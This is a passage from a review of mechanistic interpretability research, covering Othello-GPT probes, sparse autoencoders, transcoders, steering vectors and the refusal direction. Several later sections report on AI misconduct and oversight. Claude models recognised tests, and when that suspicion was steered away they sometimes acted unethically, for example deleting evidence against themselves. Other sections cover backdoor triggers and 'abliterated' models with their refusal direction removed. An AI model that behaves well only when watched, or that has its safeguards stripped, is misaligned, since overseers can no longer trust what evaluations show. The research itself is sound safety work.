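Both original claims are still correct as observations about individual neurons, but a third account has replaced them as explanations of how the network works. The third account covers only about half of the networks, all of them trained on a single group. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the episode to argue that the field needs a better way to check its papers. Chughtai and colleagues had left open whether their findings applied to larger models doing practical tasks, and neither later paper tested language models. The most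 useful result was probably the stricter standard of evidence.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves. The paper reported that the model also kept track of the board internally, and that this representation seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

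The evidence came from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a property, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only detect directions in the activations, got about 75% of squares right, while a more flexible, nonlinear probe got about 98%.

Nanda suspected that earlier linear probes of the Othello model had used the wrong labels, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and accuracy rose to 99.5%. Because the players take turns, the direction that represents a black disc on one move represents a white disc on the next, so no single direction represents black throughout the game.

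A probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information it finds, so the team tested whether it does by editing the model's activations. They added the "mine" direction for a square and checked whether the model's predicted moves matched the altered position. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. With it, they contained 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the more complicated editing method in the original study. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

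The linear finding has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported nearly identical accuracies in every layer, and found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer model. Linear probes later worked on models trained on chess games too, succeeding with "mine" and "yours" but failing with black and white, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). The latest refinement, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), treats squares and colours as separate concepts and finds structure shared by the probes for individual squares.

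The original paper's main finding, that the model tracks the board and uses that information, held up, but its claim that the model represents the board nonlinearly did not. An outsider working with two academics corrected that claim, and their simpler account gives better control over the model.

The explanation that the model works out the whole board and then reads off the legal moves has held up less well. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer where the model first had all the legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the model increasingly had the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Looser definitions of a correct board gave similar results.

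They suggested that the model also uses simpler, local rules late in the game. This is plausible because a move's legality depends only on the lines of squares that run through it, so a few facts about nearby discs may be enough. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) pursues a similar idea by searching for individual neurons that follow rules of the game. But the model still used its representation of the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation in 1,000 late positions, the predicted moves changed as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model seems to combine a real representation of the board with many shortcuts, and nobody has a complete account of how they fit together.

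The chess and Othello models are small and were trained only on game records, so these results don't show that a large language model trained on ordinary text represents anything as clearly as the Othello models represent the board. Researchers who study larger models have used the game models to test new interpretability methods, because the true position is known at every move and they can check whether a method finds it. By 2024, they were testing sparse autoencoders on both games.

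## Did sparse autoencoders, a method outsiders helped to start, hold up?

Research on sparse autoencoders grew from a short report in December 2022 into a large field. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed 138 studies of the method in language processing alone. People hoped the method would let them explore what a model represents, give a complete list of the model's features, and help with practical safety tasks. The evidence is quite different for each of these hopes.

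### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its first half, the encoder, works out how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training adjusts the numbers in W and b, and ReLU turns negative results into zero, so most features count as absent. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, weighted by these strengths, to give the rebuilt activation x̂. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

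L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses α to set its weight. If α is too low, the autoencoder uses many features at once and they are hard to interpret, but if α is too high, the autoencoder loses information. The autoencoder learns features without labels, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of the property it should detect.

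The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose the activation is the single number 2, there is one feature, and α is 1. The true strength, 2, gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, but a strength of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so training pushes the strength below its true value.

### Who did what first

Other researchers had already applied related methods to language models, and Anthropic had the general idea before the outsiders published. Its 2022 paper on superposition listed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as one way to deal with the problem. It was less clear whether a very simple version would find the right features.

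Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. Their work is a borderline case of community research because Conjecture paid its researchers. They invented a set of feature directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and made fake activations by mixing a few directions at a time. In their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they wrote that the autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, which somewhat surprised them. It worked across nearly a tenfold range of penalties, and even when its list of directions was up to eight times as long as the true one.

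They had less success with a small six-layer language model. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so they compared the sets of features found by autoencoders of different sizes, reasoning that correct sets would match and incorrect ones would probably differ. The sets often differed. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and suspected that he and his colleagues had trained the autoencoders too little.

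Anthropic's researchers were working on the same problem in parallel. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), they said they were building the infrastructure for a large study of dictionary learning, and credited Sharkey's team with having already investigated the approach. They had theoretical reasons to prefer Sharkey's kind of autoencoder, but found it more fragile than the alternatives. They also weren't sure whether the features they saw were the "fundamental truth" of a model or just a convenient lens.

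Conjecture's code was proprietary, so in June 2023 other researchers repeated the toy experiment and published their own code. Their write-up, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the experiment. The toy result was therefore reproduced within months.

That September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Sharkey supervised the project. The team members were affiliated with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, and some lived on grants. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

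They scored thousands of features with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength on other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was useless for predicting its strength. On average the features scored well above single neurons and above directions from standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

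Cunningham and colleagues also tried activation patching on the Mary-and-John task, copying individual features instead of whole activations. They needed to copy fewer sparse features than standard statistical components to change the model's answer by the same amount. But the autoencoder lost a good deal of the information the model was using. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40.

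Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), followed on 4 October. The team studied a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but in much more depth. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team had used, and found that more data made the features sharper. They also restarted features that had stopped responding to anything, and published browsable pages for every feature. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before choosing an autoencoder similar to Sharkey's, because it could handle very large datasets and they worried that stronger methods might find features the model itself could not use.

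Outsiders showed publicly that the simple method could work, then applied it to real language models shortly before Anthropic did. Anthropic contributed scale and detailed analysis. Sharkey thought his team's interim report had probably brought Anthropic's research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. This is one participant's guess, but Anthropic's notes from May 2023 also suggest that it would have arrived at the method anyway.

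### Millions of features and a wave of variants

In 2024 Anthropic tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of that work, some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, and others related to deception, flattery, bias and dangerous content. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers could change the model's answers by strengthening features like that one.

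Other laboratories also took up sparse autoencoders. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do basic research on them. Researchers designed many variants to remove the distortion that the penalty causes. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated detecting whether a feature is present from estimating its strength. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and needs no penalty. BatchTopK lets that number vary between inputs while fixing the average.

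Ready-made autoencoders made the work much cheaper for newcomers. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set for its open Gemma 2 models, and another group published Llama Scope for a Llama model. Neuronpedia, a public website, let anyone look up a feature, read an automatically generated description of it and test its effects.

Much of the research competed on how accurately a new variant rebuilt activations with the same number of active features, which was easy to measure. But a better score does not mean that the features are the ones the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. So even where true features exist, researchers have to choose the right sparsity to find them, and in a language model they have no known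 features to check against.

### A complete list of a model's features?

The hope that has held up worst is for a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the model had no dangerous behaviour, such as deception. Cunningham and colleagues called this an ambitious dream and hoped to contribute to it.

If there were one true list of features, two autoencoders with the same design and training data should both find it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. There was a hint of this in Conjecture's first report, where autoencoders of different sizes disagreed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a large improvement in stability, though stability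 is still far from perfect on real models.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its size. In Anthropic's work on Claude, an autoencoder with one million features had one for San Francisco, while one with four million had two and one with 34 million had eleven. It isn't clear which number is right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The method gives no reason to choose either the larger feature or the smaller ones as the natural unit.

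Features can also fail to activate when they should. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "the word short". Both apply whenever "short" appears. If their directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The autoencoder can instead use one combined direction for "short", with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), and rebuild the same activation with a smaller penalty. The "starts with S" feature then activates on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Researchers call this absorption. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, information can therefore be present even when its feature is inactive. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use inactive features to check that a model is not representing deception.

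Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on the Othello-playing model because the state of the board is known. In a March 2024 research report, they recovered only 9 of 180 features describing the board. This was an early attempt, but linear probes had already decoded the board almost perfectly from the same kind of model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders got broadly similar quality scores on trained models and on models with random weights, across model sizes and layers. As with the probes on BERT, the scores may partly reflect structure in the text itself, so a high average score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

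Anthropic thought its largest list of concepts for Claude was orders of magnitude short of complete. By 2025 Google DeepMind's team thought current autoencoders were clearly far from finding a true set of concepts, and was unsure such a set existed. Newer versions have reduced some of the faults. One, called Matryoshka, trains nested lists of different sizes together, and the DeepMind team thought it had made substantial progress on absorption. But nobody has shown that any version gives the guarantee Cunningham and colleagues had in mind.

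### A safety instrument?

Sparse autoencoders could be incomplete and still useful, so Google DeepMind's team tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from users, including those with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round the model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The final test set had 3,850 examples, with requests from different sources and jailbreaks that did not appear in training. It also included prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team used activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

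They compared an ordinary linear probe, which learns a weight for every number in the activation, with a sparse probe, which can use only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe did better on unfamiliar data than the probes built on sparse autoencoder features. It scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

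Another test suggests this happened because the autoencoder discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in new forms. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations for familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

The result covers only one task. Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe. They also used the autoencoder to find and remove accidental patterns in the training data, which helped the linear probe as well.

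Still, other tests gave similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by researchers who compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets, reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the team found a stronger baseline. Smith and colleagues report that the sparse probes rarely did better in this comparison, and mostly when many labels were wrong. A team at Anthropic found a small advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But simpler probes that also use the whole prompt remove much of that advantage, according to the comparison on many datasets.

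Steering is the other main use of sparse autoencoders. A researcher raises a feature's strength from f to f′ by adding (f′ − f)d to the activation, where d is the feature's direction, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't affect the change. In early 2025 the AxBench benchmark tested methods for making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave a zero overall. Autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

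Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered the best reply so far. They suspected that the features were fine but the automatic descriptions were bad. So they used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged by topic, and matched each feature to the tag that best predicted when it was active. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features then came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and that the benchmark used as a reference. The features did almost as well on layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had left out when tuning their method, as on layer 32.

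This is good evidence that poor labels explain part of the earlier failure. But the test kept only the best matches, so it covered topics for which the autoencoder already had a good feature. Someone who wants to control a particular behaviour can't choose the behaviour to suit the autoencoder. Prompting still did better, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves described steering as "controlled damage" that makes the method less useful in production.

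In a separate benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that directions built from autoencoder features scored 42.3 and directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come from the autoencoder alone.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field was probably putting too much effort into sparse autoencoders. They argued that so much effort made sense only if the method would transform the rest of interpretability, and that a real breakthrough should by then have clearly beaten simple methods. They put less of their own effort into it from then on. This criticism applies at least as much to the laboratories as to newcomers, since DeepMind had built its own team's goals around the method a year earlier. The team also made this judgement after seeing test results that nobody could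 have known in 2023.

### A tool for exploration?

Autoencoders seem most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data and doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The study of many datasets found similar flaws with simpler methods too, so autoencoders are not the only way to find them.

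Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using the Llama Scope autoencoders and the feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. They reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

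Other features were less reliable. One in layer 29, also labelled as a coffee feature, responded to "coffin" too. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of words and word pieces. Five features in layer 18 had descriptions related to coffee, but the team could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to fit each description.

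Steering was also hard to predict. Strengthening a tennis feature a little changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The answer became tennis only when the strength was doubled.

These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues did not estimate how common the faults are. Llama Scope has about 32,000 features per layer, far fewer than Anthropic's largest autoencoder, so Anthropic's features may be cleaner. Many of the failures are also failures of the automatic descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that better descriptions would help, and descriptions are easier to fix than missing or absorbed features.

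It is therefore sensible to treat each feature as a hypothesis and test it. Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice. A researcher who already knows what she wants to predict should start with a well-tuned probe, and one who wants to control the output should start with a direction taken straight from the activations. An autoencoder is more attractive when she needs a reusable set of features for many questions, or wants to discover something she had not thought to look for.

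### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point but not the step that produced them, so its list of features doesn't explain how the model computes one feature from another. Sharkey raised this gap in his review of the interim report.

Transcoders address this. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda developed them for language models in a 2024 paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder looks like a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates one of the model's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that sit between the attention layers. It receives the activation x that goes into the block and learns to predict the block's output:

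L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x̂ is the transcoder's prediction, again a sum of a few directions. The transcoder can therefore replace the block, using a few active features instead of many active neurons.

This makes it possible to trace influence between layers. If feature i in an early transcoder writes along direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later one reads along direction wⱼ, then the direct effect of i on j is

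fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ).

The strength fᵢ depends on the input, while dᵢ · wⱼ depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also used transcoders to re-examine how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year.

In March 2025, the same month as Smith and colleagues' negative results, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that relies on this kind of component. Its researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP block. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with these features, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added a correction for the transcoders' errors. They then drew a graph showing which features influenced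 which others as the model produced a particular answer.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas features to Texas features and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a label, because the intervention confirmed a step predicted from the graph.

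The method copies the original model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Without the corrections, Anthropic's replacement model gave the same top answer as the original on only about half of the prompts tested. The team said its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Smith and colleagues expected transcoders to share the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders and doubted they would transform the field soon.

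Researchers also disagree about whether the learned features are needed to trace circuits. In 2026 Aryaman Arora and colleagues argued that language model circuits are already sparse in terms of ordinary neurons, which require no extra training. Lamsiyah and colleagues want anyone who proposes a circuit built from autoencoder features to compare it with one built from neurons or attention heads and show what the features add.

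## Which outside findings became methods that others use?

Steering vectors are easy to compute, which is probably one reason they spread so quickly. Making one can be as simple as subtracting a model's activations on one short prompt from its activations on another, while training a sparse autoencoder can take billions of recorded activations. Like transcoders, steering vectors went from small outside projects to experiments on a laboratory's commercial models within about two years.

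### Steering vectors

Activation engineering grew out of work on a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Alex Turner, an independent researcher who also mentored at MATS, and his collaborators compared the network's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference a "cheese vector". When they subtracted it during a run, the network ignored the cheese. In May 2023, Turner and others described using the same technique on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) followed that August. The seven people who wrote it included two independent researchers, a MATS participant and an Anthropic employee.

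The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the property she wants, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. She subtracts one from the other, multiplies the difference by a strength c, and adds the result at the same layer while the model processes somebody else's text:

a′ = a + c(a₊ − a₋)

Here a is the ordinary activation, and a₊ and a₋ are the activations for the two prompts. Each activation in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, but suppose it had two. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (−1, 2), the steering vector is (4, −1). With a strength of 2, an activation of (−1, 5) becomes (−1, 5) + (8, −2) = (7, 3), which the later layers then process. With the real steering vector, GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

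Turner and colleagues also found that adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. It hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions. On Llama 3, a vector raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively from 41.7% to 66.9%, but made the text noticeably less fluent. The average toxicity score fell only slightly, from 0.134 to 0.112 in one model and from 0.114 to 0.108 in the other.

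The team selected its most striking examples by trying different prompt pairs until some worked and printing the best of three continuations. They disclosed this, and they repeated the demonstrations with sampling settings chosen by an outside researcher who had not seen theirs. Some vectors failed altogether. For example, the team spent an hour without finding one that made GPT-2 XL write in French.

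Somebody else would almost certainly have found the method, because others nearly had. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a language model with vectors found by a slow automatic search. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar subtraction method to make models more truthful, using dozens of examples where Turner's team needed two. Zou and colleagues published a broader set of such techniques later that year. The MATS mentor who credited the programme with all the work on steering vectors therefore claimed too much. Turner's group made the method simple and showed that it worked for many topics, but without them it would probably have come only months later.

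### How reliable is it?

The prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the property the researcher wants. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, dealt with this by averaging the differences over many pairs. If one pair gives the difference (4, −1) and another gives (2, 1), the average is (3, 0), and the accidental variation in the second number cancels out. They tested the method on several behaviours relevant to safety, including sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

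Contrastive activation addition made steering more systematic, but it was less clear that steering beat ordinary methods. On the forum post about the work, *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, one commenter asked how anyone knew that the vector had reduced sycophancy more than further training could have. Another suggested testing this by training a single layer on the same examples. Turner's team had found that steering worked better than prompting, but they made that comparison on OPT, a model not trained to follow instructions. Prompting later outperformed steering on AxBench.

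The most important correction came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues at University College London and the nonprofit FAR AI, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied Rimsky's method to a Llama 2 model and a Qwen model, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model preferred the target answer. They defined the question's steerability as the slope of that preference against steering strength. If raising the strength from 0 to 1 raises the preference from 1 to 3, the steerability is 2. If the preference instead falls from 1 to 0.5, the steerability is −0.5 and the vector is pushing the model away from the target answer.

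Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which hid the variation. On many of the 40 sets, the vector made the target answer *less* likely for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from the answer labels. The model could be easier to steer towards answers labelled A than those labelled B, or the reverse, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Vectors that worked on the original prompts often still worked when the instructions around the question changed, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a problem because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

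Later research has begun to explain the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences point the same way as their average. In the two-number example, (4, −1) and (2, 1) both point roughly the same way as their average, (3, 0). If the second difference had been (−3, 2), the average would have been (0.5, 0.5), which is close to neither difference. A researcher can check how well the differences align before steering.

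Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note from November, argues against relying on the theory behind the method. Turner's paper had treated the success of steering as evidence that a model represents a concept as a direction, with more of the direction meaning more of the concept. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards any of four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he adds it. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results don't show that ordinary steering vectors often behave this way. They do show that researchers can infer little about a vector's effect at one strength from its success at another. Hewitt advises researchers to test thoroughly and stop relying on the hypothesis.

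Hewitt agrees that steering works well in practice, and by late 2026 it had become routine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could control its behaviour as well as other tools, including trained steering methods, and the neurons came close. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes an AI system using the method. GPT-6 Astra, asked to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics, found that the Qwen model kept repeating itself, built a direction from pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used it to edit the weights. ZhiW and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego showed that the edit was equivalent to a form of activation steering.

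### Steering inside the laboratories

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published *Persona Vectors*, which automated the subtraction for character traits. A user describes a trait such as sycophancy, and a language model writes the contrasting instructions and questions. The researchers used the resulting vectors to track a model's drift during a conversation or further training, and to flag training data likely to increase that drift. They also added the unwanted vector during training, which reduced the model's own shift in that direction. They tested these methods on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters.

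Anthropic has also used steering to test a model before releasing it. Many AI models recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

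The researchers therefore steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four came from contrasting prompts, which is essentially Turner's method; one was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour.

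This is probably the best evidence that an outside finding has helped with a real safety problem. Asking the model to believe that a scenario is real could make it more suspicious, whereas steering acts on the suspicion directly. But Anthropic set the steering strengths by trial and error, and acknowledged that steering might have damaged the model's reasoning or that the vectors might have mixed suspicion with ethics. The effect also varied by scenario. In one other test misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and in a test about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%).

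Others have done similar experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Hua and colleagues, who weakened a model's test-specific behaviour by changing its activations. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic again studied the effects of suppressing representations of being tested in Claude Mythos. These experiments have not settled how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave little or no estimate of this.

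Steering vectors have also appeared in plans for a commercial product. In June 2026 the documentation for Claude Fable 5 listed them among the methods Anthropic could use, without telling the user, to make the model less helpful to people developing rival frontier models. Ready (2026) pointed this out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and objected that a developer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused or Anthropic had held it back. Two days later Anthropic apologised, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

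In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie called the maze work promising because it might let people change a system's goal without understanding the whole system. But he wasn't sure that steering vectors counted as interpretability or did much that prompting couldn't, and he didn't see how anyone could use them reliably against deception. The work on test awareness partly answers his doubt about prompting, since suppressing the vectors exposed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. His doubt about deception still stands. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models. A direction built from general questions did no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs protection would not know the trigger.

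### The refusal direction

Arditi had come to persona vectors from another MATS project, which Neel Nanda supervised in the winter of 2023–24. In a forum post in April 2024 and a paper that June, Arditi and colleagues reported that in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, whether the model refused a request depended largely on a single direction in its activations. When they suppressed the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

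Someone else would probably have found this result on refusal soon, because Zou and colleagues had already steered models towards honesty and refusal was an obvious behaviour to try next. The MATS team contributed a clean result that held across model families and sizes. The result also showed how fragile the safety training of open models is, because anyone who can download a model's weights can also change its activations.

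People quickly put that finding to use. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their refusal direction has been removed. Some have millions of downloads. Safety researchers use a few of them for testing, but individuals uploaded most of them, and users can't easily check what else the uploader changed. This is one of the most widely used findings to come out of the training programmes. It is much less certain that it has made anyone safer, although it is useful to know about a lasting weakness in open models.

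Later researchers corrected the idea that refusal is a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of these corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. When a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the model may still represent the request as harmful, and a monitor could check for that.

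Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusals made for different reasons. Besides refusing unsafe requests, a model may decline requests that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused 30–50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety.

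Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The manner of refusal differed by direction, with one leading to talk of policy and another to requests for missing details. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to particular styles. So Arditi's finding holds up well as a way of controlling refusal and less well as an account of how models represent it. An experiment that only pushes activations along a line can't show whether a direction that controls refusal is also how the model represents it.

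### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, two MATS participants, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, made the best-known accidental discovery of the period. They were grouping the tokens in a model's vocabulary by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and found odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" near the centre of the embedding space. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models evaded the request, insulted them or produced a different word, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

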